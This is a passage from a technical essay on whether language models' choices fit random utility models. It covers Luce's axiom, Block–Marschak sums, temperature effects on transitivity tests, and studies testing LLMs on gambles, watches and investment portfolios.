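The design could also produce even counts without indifference. Suppose a model ignores the gambles and answers "1" with probability 0.7. Song and colleagues reset the seed before every trial and used the same ten seeds for every prompt. The same seed with the same probabilities returns the same label, so if seven seeds lead to "1" when A comes first, the same seven lead to "1" when B comes first. A then receives seven answers in one order and three in the other. Every pair splits exactly 10 to 10, so the Bayes factor is 1 for the weak form and about 19 for the mixture. With fresh seeds, the counts would vary as real coin tosses do and would sometimes contain false cycles.

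Sharing seeds also matters for models that do respond to the gambles. Suppose the model answers "1" with probability 0.62 when A comes first and 0.58 when B does, so it chooses A 52% of the time overall. In the simplest sampling method, each seed supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the model answers "1" if that number is below the probability of "1". Each seed then produces one choice of A and one of B, unless its number falls between 0.58 and 0.62. The model would choose A exactly ten times out of 20 about two thirds of the time, whereas with 20 independent answers the number of A choices would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The Bayes factors assume independent answers, both within a pair and across pairs, so they misstate the strength of the evidence. The duplicate in the published list of seeds weakens the evidence further, because nine distinct seeds with one counted twice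 give only as much information as about 8.3 independent draws.

The 2026 follow-up avoids these problems by reading token probabilities from 20 models. With probabilities averaged over the two orders, base models satisfied the mixture inequalities in an average of 28.5 of 30 cases, compared with 24.9 for instruction-tuned models. Base models satisfied the weak form in an average of 19.9 cases, and instruction-tuned models in 24.4. Near-even choices would produce this pattern. No base model followed a single ranking at least 75% of the time on every pair in any of the 30 cases. Llama 3 Instruct with 70 billion parameters, whose choices had favoured the weak form in 2025, did so in eight cases. Song and colleagues use the coin argument to explain a related result, that the mixture fits better at higher temperatures.

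However, the base models' choices probably leaned in a fairly consistent order, but too weakly for 20 sampled answers to reveal it. If each deviation from an even split were in a random direction, a set of five gambles would satisfy the weak form about 12% of the time, but the base models did so about 66% of the time. A moderate preference could also make the mixture look better, because a chooser who follows one ranking 70% of the time on every pair satisfies both models, and the mixture has the higher ceiling. The 2025 counts could distinguish these explanations, because most counts would be close to 10 out of 20 if the choices were nearly even and closer to 14 if the preference were moderate.

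## Tests that vary the set of options

People with different preferences can choose between pairs at the same rates. In an earlier example, two people split every pair evenly, although one alternated between the rankings xyz and zyx and the other between xzy and yzx. Their choices differ when they choose from all three options at once. The first person never picks y, which is in the middle of both of their rankings, and the second never picks z for the same reason.

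Tests with larger sets can also reveal choices that look orderly in pairs but fit no mixture of rankings. Below, P(x, S) is the probability of picking x from the set S, so P(x over y) is P(x, {x, y}).

### Luce's choice axiom and the two buses

The simplest rule linking sets of different sizes is Duncan Luce's choice axiom. Suppose that S is part of a larger set T, that x is in S, and that every option has some chance of being chosen. Then

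P(x, T) = P(S, T) × P(x, S)

where P(S, T) is the probability that the choice from T is one of the options in S. Dividing this equation by the same equation for another option y in S gives

P(x, T) / P(y, T) = P(x, S) / P(y, S)

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged. If v(x) is the probability of picking x from the full set of options, then P(x, S), the probability of picking x from a subset S, is v(x) divided by the sum of v over S. This formula, known as the multinomial logit model, extends the Bradley–Terry formula to larger sets. For example, if x, y and z have strengths proportional to v of 4, 2 and 1, the chooser picks x 4/7 of the time and y 2/7 of the time from all three, and picks x 2/3 of the time when only x and y are available. The odds of x over y are 2 to 1 in both cases. Seshadri and Ugander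 (2020) say in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that researchers mostly adopt this model because it is easy to work with, despite many claimed violations in experiments.

A chooser can violate Luce's axiom without being inconsistent. Suppose a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The commuter still drives half the time and otherwise takes whichever bus comes first, so each bus has a probability of 1/4. The odds of taking the car rather than the red bus have risen from 1:1 to 2:1. Under the axiom, they would have stayed at 1:1, and since the two buses are equally likely, the commuter would now drive only a third of the time.

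The commuter's choices are a mixture of four equally weighted rankings: car, red, blue; car, blue, red; red, blue, car; and blue, red, car. A violation of Luce's axiom therefore rejects the multinomial logit model, but not the mixture-of-rankings model.

Testing the axiom also takes many answers. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the square root of d, the combined size of the sets tested. If the researcher tests every set of two or more options, d is 75 with five options and about 2.4 million with 18, so the minimum number of answers roughly doubles with every two options added. If the researcher tests only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of options.

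### Regularity and the Block–Marschak sums

Mixtures of rankings satisfy a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option to a set never raises the probability of choosing one already there. A ranking that puts x first in the larger set also puts x first in the smaller one, so enlarging the set cannot make x more likely to be chosen. The commuter's choices satisfy regularity, because the probability of choosing the car stays at 1/2 and that of choosing the red bus falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

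Regularity implies the triangle inequality. Under regularity, P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(z over x) are at least as large as the respective probabilities of picking x, y and z from all three options. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the three pairwise probabilities add up to at least 1. The same argument applies to the reversed pairs, so the original three pairwise probabilities add up to at most 2.

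The size of each drop is informative too. When z joins x and y, the probability of x falls by P(x, {x, y}) − P(x, {x, y, z}). In a mixture of rankings, this drop is the share of occasions on which x beats y but loses to z, which is the weight of the ranking zxy. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak extended this idea to any number of options. For an option x in a set S, the Block–Marschak sum is

K(x, S) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) P(x, T), over all sets T that contain S

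where |S| is the number of options in S. The sum starts with P(x, S), subtracts the probability of x in every set with one extra option, adds it back for every set with two extra options, and so on. In a mixture of rankings, K(x, S) is the probability that x ranks above everything else in S and below everything outside S. It therefore cannot be negative.

Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978. Given the choice probabilities for every set, some mixture of rankings produces them all if no Block–Marschak sum is negative.

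With three options, the proof is short. The six sums for pairs are the weights of the six rankings, and they always add up to 1, so they form a valid mixture as long as none is negative. The other sums then can't be negative either, because the sums for the full set are choice probabilities and each sum for a single option is the total of two sums for pairs.

Suppose the chooser in the opening example picks gambles A, B and C from the full set with probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35.

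| Option and pair | Probability in the pair | Probability in the full set | Block–Marschak sum | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from A and B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | C-A-B |
| B from A and B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | C-B-A |
| B from B and C | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 | A-B-C |
| C from B and C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 | A-C-B |
| A from A and C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | B-A-C |
| C from A and C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | B-C-A |

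No sum is negative, so the choices pass the test. We can also use the sums to recover the mixture that produced the example, which we could not determine from the pairs alone. With four options, the 24 rankings have 23 free weights, but the sets provide only 17 free probabilities, so several mixtures can again fit the same data.

The majority cycle tightly limits how often each gamble can be chosen from the full set. By regularity, the probability of choosing A from that set cannot exceed 0.40, and the limits for B and C are 0.30 and 0.35. These limits add up to 1.05 and the probabilities must add up to 1, so each probability must be within 0.05 of its limit. A chooser with the same cycle who picked each gamble a third of the time would fail, because one third is above the limit for B. Asking about all three gambles together is therefore a much stricter test of this chooser than asking about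 the pairs again.

### A decoy effect that pairs cannot reveal

Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Flat x is close to work but expensive, and flat y is cheap but far away. Flat z costs the same as x and is slightly further from work, so it is worse than x in one respect and better in none, although it is still closer than y. Marketing researchers call z a decoy. These are invented probabilities with a typical decoy effect:

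| Set offered | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| y and z | | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| x and z | 1.00 | | 0.00 |
| x, y and z | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The choices between pairs satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, so a mixture of rankings could produce them on their own. But adding z raises the probability of x from 0.50 to 0.60, although nobody picks z. The Block–Marschak sum for x in the first set is −0.10, so no mixture can produce all of these choices, because the ranking zxy would need a weight of −10%.

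With four or more options, the sums also rule out some patterns of choice that satisfy regularity. Suppose a chooser picks x over y with probability 0.50, and that adding either w or z lowers the probability of choosing x to 0.40, while adding both lowers it to 0.10. The probability falls with each addition, as regularity requires. But since w and z each lower it by 0.10 alone, in a mixture they can lower it by at most 0.20 together, and here they lower it by 0.40. The Block–Marschak sum is 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.10, or −0.20.

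### Finding the nearest mixture

When choice frequencies violate an inequality, researchers need to know how far the data are from the nearest mixture and whether chance could explain it. Kitamura and Stoye (2018) developed a general test for this in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*. They designed it for household spending, where each set is a budget, but it also works for lists of options.

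The first step is to list the rankings and write each as a column of zeros and ones, with a one for the top-ranked option in each set and zeros for the others. The three flats and four sets give six columns of nine entries each. If A is the table of these columns and ν is a list of weights on the rankings, the mixture's choice probabilities are Aν.

Next, a computer finds the non-negative weights that bring Aν as close as possible to the observed frequencies π̂. The test statistic is

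J = N × min ‖π̂ − Aν‖²

where N is the number of observations and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. J is zero if some mixture fits exactly. For the flats, the nearest mixture has x chosen about 54.7% of the time both against y alone and from all three, with small adjustments elsewhere. The squared differences add up to 0.0093, so the distance is about 0.097.

The last step judges this distance by resampling. The test draws thousands of new data sets from the observed answers, with replacement, so that they vary about as much as repeated experiments would. These data sets are centered on the observed frequencies, which may not fit any mixture, so the test shifts them to center on a mixture instead. It then measures the distance from each shifted data set to its nearest mixture. The p-value is the share of these distances at least as large as the original one.

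The nearest mixture to a point outside the polytope lies on the polytope's surface. Ordinary methods misjudge how much chance could explain there, as in Tversky's experiment, so Kitamura and Stoye add a correction. They give every ranking a small minimum weight during the resampling, which moves the mixture slightly inwards (Smeulders, 2018, *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*).

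The decoy's effect on x would be hard to detect in a small experiment. If the probability of choosing x were the same in both sets, near 0.55, a gap of at least 0.10 in the same direction would still appear about 30% of the time with 20 answers per set, but less than once in a thousand times with 500. When Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British household spending, the estimated choices did not fit a mixture exactly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

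### Too many rankings to list

Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, ten in 3.6 million, and 18 in about 6.4 quadrillion. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) calculate that even with 13 options, storing how every ranking orders every pair would take about 61 gigabytes. The computer must also find the mixture of rankings nearest to each resampled data set, and there are often 10,000 of these data sets. Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a table of probabilities fits any mixture is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

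Column generation avoids listing all the rankings. The computer starts with a few and finds their nearest mixture, v. It then searches for a ranking whose column a satisfies

(π̂ − v) · (a − v) > 0

If a ranking meets this condition, moving a short way from v towards a brings the mixture closer to the data. The computer adds that ranking to the list, finds the new nearest mixture and searches again. When no ranking meets the condition, v is the nearest of all possible mixtures, even though most rankings never entered the list. Smeulders adapted the resampling to this method by giving the minimum weight to only some of the rankings.

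The search for the next ranking is still slow because it is itself a hard problem. Chang and colleagues turn it into a search for the shortest path through a network whose points are the possible sets of options. A path starts at the empty set and adds one option at a time, from worst to best, so every path is a ranking. In a mixture, the total weight of the paths that reach the set S by adding x is the Block–Marschak sum K(x, S). With 18 options, the network has only 262,144 points.

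In one test, this reduced the computing time from 57 hours to 25 minutes. The data came from a pilot experiment in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022). Participants could choose from up to 24 options or keep a default. If people keep the default more often when options are added, they violate regularity, and too much choice may be the reason. The test did not reject the mixture on the pilot data (p = 0.14), but Dean and colleagues report strong evidence of choice overload in their main experiment.

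### People choosing from every set of gambles

Earlier tests on people had mostly used pairs, or one pair and one set of three. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (2020), McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues had 141 people choose six times from every set of two or more that can be formed from five gambles, 26 sets in all. The gambles were Tversky's, with prizes updated to 2014 dollars. Participants received $10 and played one of the gambles they had chosen.

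McCausland and colleagues calculated each participant's Bayes factor for the mixture of rankings. Their prior linked the probabilities in different sets and assigned about 6% of its probability to mixtures, so the Bayes factor could not exceed about 17.

| Bayes factor for a mixture of rankings | Participants |
|---|---|
| Above 2.7 | 22 |
| 1 to 2.7 | 93 |
| 0.37 to 1 | 17 |
| 0.05 to 0.37 | 5 |
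| Below 0.02 | 4 |

The data favoured the mixture for 115 people and clearly counted against it for the other four, each of whom had a posterior probability of a mixture below 0.1%. For most of the 115, the evidence was barely worth mentioning, as expected with only six answers per set, but the combined results gave strong evidence that a large majority of people fitted the model.

As with pairs, someone who picks at random also passes the test. Better evidence of preferences comes from 40 extra questions mixed in with the others. Some of these included a gamble that was better or worse than all the other options. Of the 141 participants, 100 never passed over the better gamble or chose the worse one, so most were clearly not choosing at random.

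The researchers also learned little from the experiment about the rules that go beyond regularity. Among the choice probabilities that satisfied regularity, the share that also satisfied every Block–Marschak inequality was about 73% both before and after they took the data into account. The gambles also didn't include a decoy. McCausland and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by Rieskamp and others, which found that the decoy effect was the only documented violation of regularity, but that it was "highly robust". The experiment therefore supports mixtures of rankings for these gambles but provides little evidence about sets designed to provoke a violation.

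*A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024) reports a later experiment with a wider range of options. It surveyed 1,042 Canadians on 32 topics, from pizza toppings to flight itineraries, some chosen to provoke decoy and similar effects. Each person saw one set of options per topic, and about 40 people answered each set. If each person's choices follow a mixture of rankings, the population's choices do too, because averaging mixtures gives another mixture. For most topics, the evidence either slightly favoured regularity and the full mixture model or was close to neutral. But averaging over different people can hide a decoy effect that only some of them show.

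### Two language models and 18 watches

Chang and colleagues also tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. They told each model that it was buying an Apple Watch for itself, listed the options with their size, colour and price, and required it to reply with only a number. From 18 watches, the researchers took all 153 pairs, all 816 sets of three and 3% of the sets of each larger size, for a total of 8,807 sets. They asked about each set 2,000 times and shuffled the order of the watches every time, for about 17.6 million answers per model.

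| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest mixture | 13.39 | 7.22 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.94 to 14.84 | 5.45 to 8.99 |
| p-value | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Both models clearly fail. Chang and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times, using a different method from Kitamura and Stoye's. Their program took about two minutes per model, while existing programs had not finished after 24 hours.

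With so many answers, even a trivial misfit could be statistically significant, so its size matters more than the p-value. Dividing 13.39 by the square root of 8,807 gives a typical distance of 0.14 per set. In a pair, that equals moving ten percentage points from one watch to the other. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the equivalent shift is about five points. Both misfits are substantial, but the total distance does not show which sets cause them. About two thirds of the sets contain seven to 11 watches, so the result mostly concerns long lists.

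The models may violate regularity because they choose less carefully from longer lists. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking and picks the better watch from each pair 98% of the time, but answers at random half the time when it sees ten watches. The worst watch then wins 2% of the time in pairs and 5% of the time in the set of ten, which violates regularity. Random answers at the same rate in every set would not cause a violation, because they are equivalent to a mixture of rankings. The result therefore rules out any fixed mixture of rankings, including scores with the same noise in every set, but not a single ranking with errors that depend on the length of the list.

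Chang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek V4 Flash departs less from the mixture model than GPT-6 Luna does. But DeepSeek V4 Flash also seems less decisive. They set the width of each confidence interval by how far the resampled frequencies differed from the observed ones, which depends on how evenly the model spread its answers. Those widths imply that two answers to the same set would agree about 52% of the time for GPT-6 Luna and 29% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 14% for random choice.

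Making choices more random reduces the distance. A model that copied GPT-6 Luna's choices half the time and picked at random otherwise would have a distance of at most 6.7. It would score better than DeepSeek V4 Flash, even though it would differ from GPT-6 Luna only in ignoring the watches half the time.

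## What logits and temperature reveal about preference

Raising a model's temperature makes its answers noisier, much as mixing in random picks would, but does not change the logits. We might therefore be able to read the preference from the logits instead of the answer percentages.

### Softmax as scores plus noise

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, a set of conference slides, argue that the logits are utilities. On their account, softmax sampling is exactly the choice model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972, and they add that this is "Not an analogy". (The vocabulary is confusing here. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, machine-learning researchers use "logits" for the raw scores, while economists use "multinomial logit" for the probabilities that the softmax produces.)

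The mathematical claim is correct. Give each token i the total uᵢ + Tεᵢ, where uᵢ is its logit, T is the temperature and the εᵢ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the highest total. If εᵢ happens to equal t, token i beats token j whenever εⱼ is below t + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals and averaging over t, with the same substitution as in the two-option case, gives

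P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−sK) ds = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T)

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/T) turns it into the softmax formula. The temperature is therefore the size of the noise, a result that *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) also derives.

But the noise doesn't have to be in the model. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) assumes Gumbel noise partly because it keeps the sampling separate from the model's own representations. A program can produce the same token probabilities without Gumbel noise by drawing one number between 0 and 1 and looking up the matching token.

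The equivalence between softmax and score-plus-noise choice holds whether or not the chooser has preferences. Any list of positive probabilities can be written as a softmax at temperature 1 by giving each item the score log P(i). A loaded die that lands on six 30% of the time, more often than on any other face, therefore has an exact score-plus-noise model in which six has the highest "utility".

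Luce's choice axiom holds automatically within one prompt. If the software deletes a token after the model has computed the logits and then rescales the remaining probabilities, the odds between the remaining tokens do not change. Deleting an option from the prompt can change those odds, because the model then computes new logits. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) connects Gumbel noise to this axiom.

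The logits amount to a preference only if they are stable from one prompt to the next. In the opening example, the logit gap is 0.85 for A over B and 0.62 for B over C. If each gamble had one fixed score, the gap for A over C would have to be their sum, 1.47, and the model would choose A over C 81% of the time. It actually does so 40% of the time, which is a gap of −0.41. Scores plus noise can fit any one of the three prompts perfectly, but no single set of scores fits all three. With ten options, there are 45 gaps to fit and only nine free differences between scores, so a single set of scores can fail in many ways.

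Buchanan and Foster recognise this in their full paper, where they treat the axioms of choice as restrictions to test, not as consequences of the softmax. The equivalence does let them measure the score gap better, because they can read it directly from an open model's logits without assuming a noise distribution.

### What temperature changes

Dividing the softmax formula for option x by the formula for option y cancels the sum and leaves

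P(x) / P(y) = exp((u(x) − u(y)) / T)

The odds at temperature T are therefore the odds at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/T. Halving the temperature squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root. In a choice between two options, each choice probability p becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

This expression increases with p and equals 1/2 when p is 1/2. Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity depend only on how the probabilities compare with each other and with 1/2, so changing the temperature doesn't change whether a model satisfies them. If the odds multiply, as the Bradley–Terry rule requires, they still multiply after a change in temperature, because it raises them all to the same power.

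The triangle inequality lacks this protection because it adds and subtracts probabilities. In the earlier example, the probabilities are 0.6 for x over y, 0.6 for y over z and 0.4 for x over z.

| Temperature | x over y, and y over z | x over z | Triangle sum (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.51 |

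The majority choices form the same cycle in every row. A mixture of rankings can produce these choices at a temperature of 1 but not at temperatures below about 0.58, even though the logits are the same in each case.

The same can happen without a majority cycle. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70 satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.90, which is below the limit of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.94, 0.94 and 0.84, and the result is 1.04. Moderate stochastic transitivity prevents this, because it implies the triangle inequality and holds at every temperature if it holds at one. If it fails, a low enough temperature will break the triangle inequality, except in some cases with exact ties. Someone who wants a verdict that does not depend on the temperature should therefore test moderate stochastic transitivity.

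Conversely, a high enough temperature makes any set of logits pass the mixture test. A model that follows the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x 80% of the time on each pair fails clearly at a temperature of 1, but at 2 the 80% falls to 67%, and the triangle sum is exactly 1. (This assumes that the researcher rescales the label probabilities to add up to 1, since a high temperature also spreads probability over the rest of the vocabulary.) It still fails the weak form, but at a temperature of 10 the majorities are only 53%, and few experiments collect enough answers to detect them. Song and colleagues found a better fit at higher temperatures, as this arithmetic predicts.

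Temperature has a similar effect on larger sets. Changing it preserves independence of irrelevant alternatives, which depends on odds, but can violate regularity. Suppose a model picks x over y 45% of the time. When z is also available, it picks x 40% of the time, and y and z 30% each. Adding z lowers the probability of both x and y, which is consistent with regularity. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of x is 31% in the pair and 61% in the set of three, so adding z now appears to make x much more attractive.

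Huang and Diggans report that the preference distributions of their nine models were robust to changes of temperature and to greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. For one-token answers, however, the softmax keeps the same option most probable at every temperature, so a stable top choice is weak evidence of a firm preference.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

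In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested stability across prompts on seven open models and five private ones, all at temperature 1. None of the models reasoned before answering. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, asked the model to reply with A or B, and ended with "I choose Option". Returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which gives 170 possible portfolios. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the open models and mostly counted 20 to 50 answers per question for the private ones. Except when measuring the effect of position, they presented the pairs in both orders and averaged the log-odds.

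Six indices, each between 0 and 1, summarise the results:

- *Completeness* is the share of probability on the permitted labels.
- *Reflexivity* offers the same portfolio twice, as A and as B, and scores 1 if the model splits evenly.
- *Monotonicity* checks that the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.
- *Transitivity* looks for majority cycles.
- *Continuity* moves a portfolio step by step from worse than a fixed alternative to better, and checks that the model's majority switches along the way.
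- *Independence* adds a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, and measures how far the odds between those two move.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity, and ten scored above 0.95 on completeness. The continuity score does not show that log-odds change smoothly, because a model whose log-odds jumped from −5 to +5 in one step would also pass. The completeness score reflects only the format of the reply, and a model may put all its probability on A and B because the prompt permits nothing else. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", these neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the replies to questions about stated preferences.

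The independence score is easier to interpret as a change in odds. If the odds between two portfolios change by a factor f when the third appears, the score is 2/(1 + f), so f = (2 − score)/score. The published scores are averages over many menus, so the factors below are approximate.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Change in odds | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
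| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15.4-fold | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6-fold | 0.007 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2-fold | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1-fold | 0.008 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0-fold | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0-fold | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4-fold | 0.004 |
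| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1-fold | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6-fold | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5-fold | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4-fold | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.17-fold | 0.009 |

The transitivity scores are high, but random answers would score 0.5. Buchanan and Foster score a set of three portfolios only if the first two answers form a chain, such as a over b and b over c, and a random third answer then fits that ranking half the time. Also, in a third of the pairs one portfolio was plainly better, and every open model chose it. Buchanan and Foster give the lowest transitivity score as 0.957 in the text, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Sampling error on close pairs may explain some of Haiku's cycles, but it cannot explain the open models'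 cycles because their logits are exact.

### What the failures reject

A majority cycle is evidence against a single ranking with noise, but a low independence score is definite evidence only against the logit model with fixed scores, as the example of the red and blue buses showed.

It may count against more than that, depending on numbers the index leaves out. Suppose the model splits evenly between a and b, then picks a 94% of the time when the inferior portfolio c is added, hardly ever choosing c. The odds of a over b have changed fifteenfold, and adding c has made the model choose a more often, which violates regularity and rules out every mixture of rankings. Suppose instead that the model picks a over b 99.9% of the time, and that adding c raises a's share of the choices that go to a or b to 99.99%. The odds have changed tenfold, but few people would call that a change of preference,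 and if c takes even 0.1% of all choices, regularity holds. Buchanan and Foster think the order of the options stays relatively stable and that the instability shows only near indifference.

Large logits also lower the index. For a menu with a score of 0.122, doubling the temperature would reduce the fifteenfold change to about fourfold and raise the score to 0.41. Buchanan and Foster saw this effect when they trained three copies of a Llama model to express the same risk attitude at different logit scales. The scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 at scales of 1, 2 and 4.

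Dividing each model's shift in log-odds by κ, its change in log-odds per percentage point of return, gives a fairer comparison. κ is 1.48 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the inferior portfolio therefore has about the same effect as 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama. By this rough measure, Gemma 4 is the most stable of the seven open models, although it has the worst score in the table.

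Reflexivity has a similar weakness, since tiny differences between labels count heavily when the logits are large. In the open models, position decided 14% of choices with a trade-off between risk and return and 42% of choices between portfolios of about equal value to the model, but none where one portfolio was plainly better. These results, from Buchanan and Foster's own appendix, contradict their claim that position bias has no economic consequence because it decides only choices between identical portfolios.

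### Measuring and training risk aversion

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

and that the logit gap is κ times the difference in value. A positive β means risk aversion. Because β is a ratio of two slopes, multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged, so in principle the estimate does not depend on the temperature. κ does depend on it if the researcher sees only sampled choices, which reveal κ/T. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) likewise separates the precision that a researcher estimates from the temperature that the software applies, and cites a 2011 argument by Wilcox that such precisions are not comparable across contexts unless one first puts utility on a common scale.

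Every model came out risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for the smaller Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. On the fitted values, if the models had to choose between a safe portfolio (6% return, 15% standard deviation) and a risky one (12% return, 35% standard deviation), Qwen would choose the risky one 69% of the time and Ministral would choose it 34% of the time.

The formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps on menus the researchers had selected to make the estimates precise. On randomly drawn menus this fell to between 48% and 71%, though β itself changed little. Rewording the prompt changed β much more in some models. In a compact format with the same numbers, the small Llama model's β dropped from 0.0091 to 0.00015, or almost no risk aversion, and Ministral's dropped to 0.0043. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings.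 The Llama model's sixtyfold change between two layouts of the question is far larger than the nearly fourfold difference between models, so its risk aversion has no definite meaning unless the prompt is specified.

Buchanan and Foster then tried to give the small Llama model a risk attitude by fine-tuning it until the logit gap for each training menu matched κ times the difference in value under a chosen β. They also penalised the model for favouring a label, forming cycles, or changing the odds when an inferior option appeared. On new menus, a target β of 0.0001 gave an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 gave 0.00456. These misses are small, at 13% and 1%. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are about four and three and a half reported standard errors from their targets.

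The two trained models scored 0.95 and 0.80 on independence, and both scored above 0.98 on reflexivity. The extra penalties targeted these properties, so the scores show what training can achieve but are weak evidence about untrained models. An earlier version without those penalties is more informative. It also reached the low-risk-aversion target, and the formula fitted more than 99.9% of the variation, but its independence score was only 0.36. A model can follow a utility function almost perfectly when choosing between two options and still change its odds several-fold when a third is added.

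### Answers that follow reasoning

All of this depends on the answer being one token. If the model writes a reasoning text z before it gives the answer y to a question x, then, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets out,

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), over all reasoning texts z

The temperature acts on every token of z as well as on the answer, and raising each term to a power is not the same as raising the sum to that power. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model's reasoning opens with "risk" 40% of the time, "return" 30% and "growth" 30%. The first opening always leads to portfolio A and the other two always lead to B, so the model chooses B 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of "risk" rises to 61% and B falls to 39%, whereas the rule for single tokens would predict 84% for B. The majority reverses because A has the most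 probable single opening, while B's probability is split between two less probable ones. For reasoned answers, a change of temperature can therefore create or remove a majority cycle, so even the weak form needs a stated temperature.

The first token and the finished answer can differ even without long reasoning. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Wang and colleagues, who found that the option with the most probable first token was often not the one the model named in its written answer, especially in models that follow instructions poorly. Reordering the options also changed the written answers less than it changed the first-token choices.

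Buchanan and Foster asked four of their open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. κ rose in all four, nearly fivefold in the small Llama model, so the choices became more decisive. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. The estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction in Qwen 3. If these estimates come from the logits that follow one reasoning text per question, part of the gain in decisiveness is automatic, because the model is nearly certain to choose the option it has just argued for.

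*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) makes a larger comparison using 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best. Models chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A consistent chooser should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one. The table gives the percentage of choice-rate curves that never fell and the percentage with a statistically significant trend.

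| Model | Never fell, no reasoning | Never fell, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning made five of the six models more consistent by the main measure. Some of that improvement may come from flatter curves, because trends became rarer in all six models, and a curve that stays at zero because the model always picks the alternative never falls. Ajayi and colleagues report a temperature of 0 throughout. At that setting, a model without reasoning should give the same answer each time, so 20 trials amount to little more than one answer for each order of the options. The experiment then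 shows which logit is higher, but not by how much.

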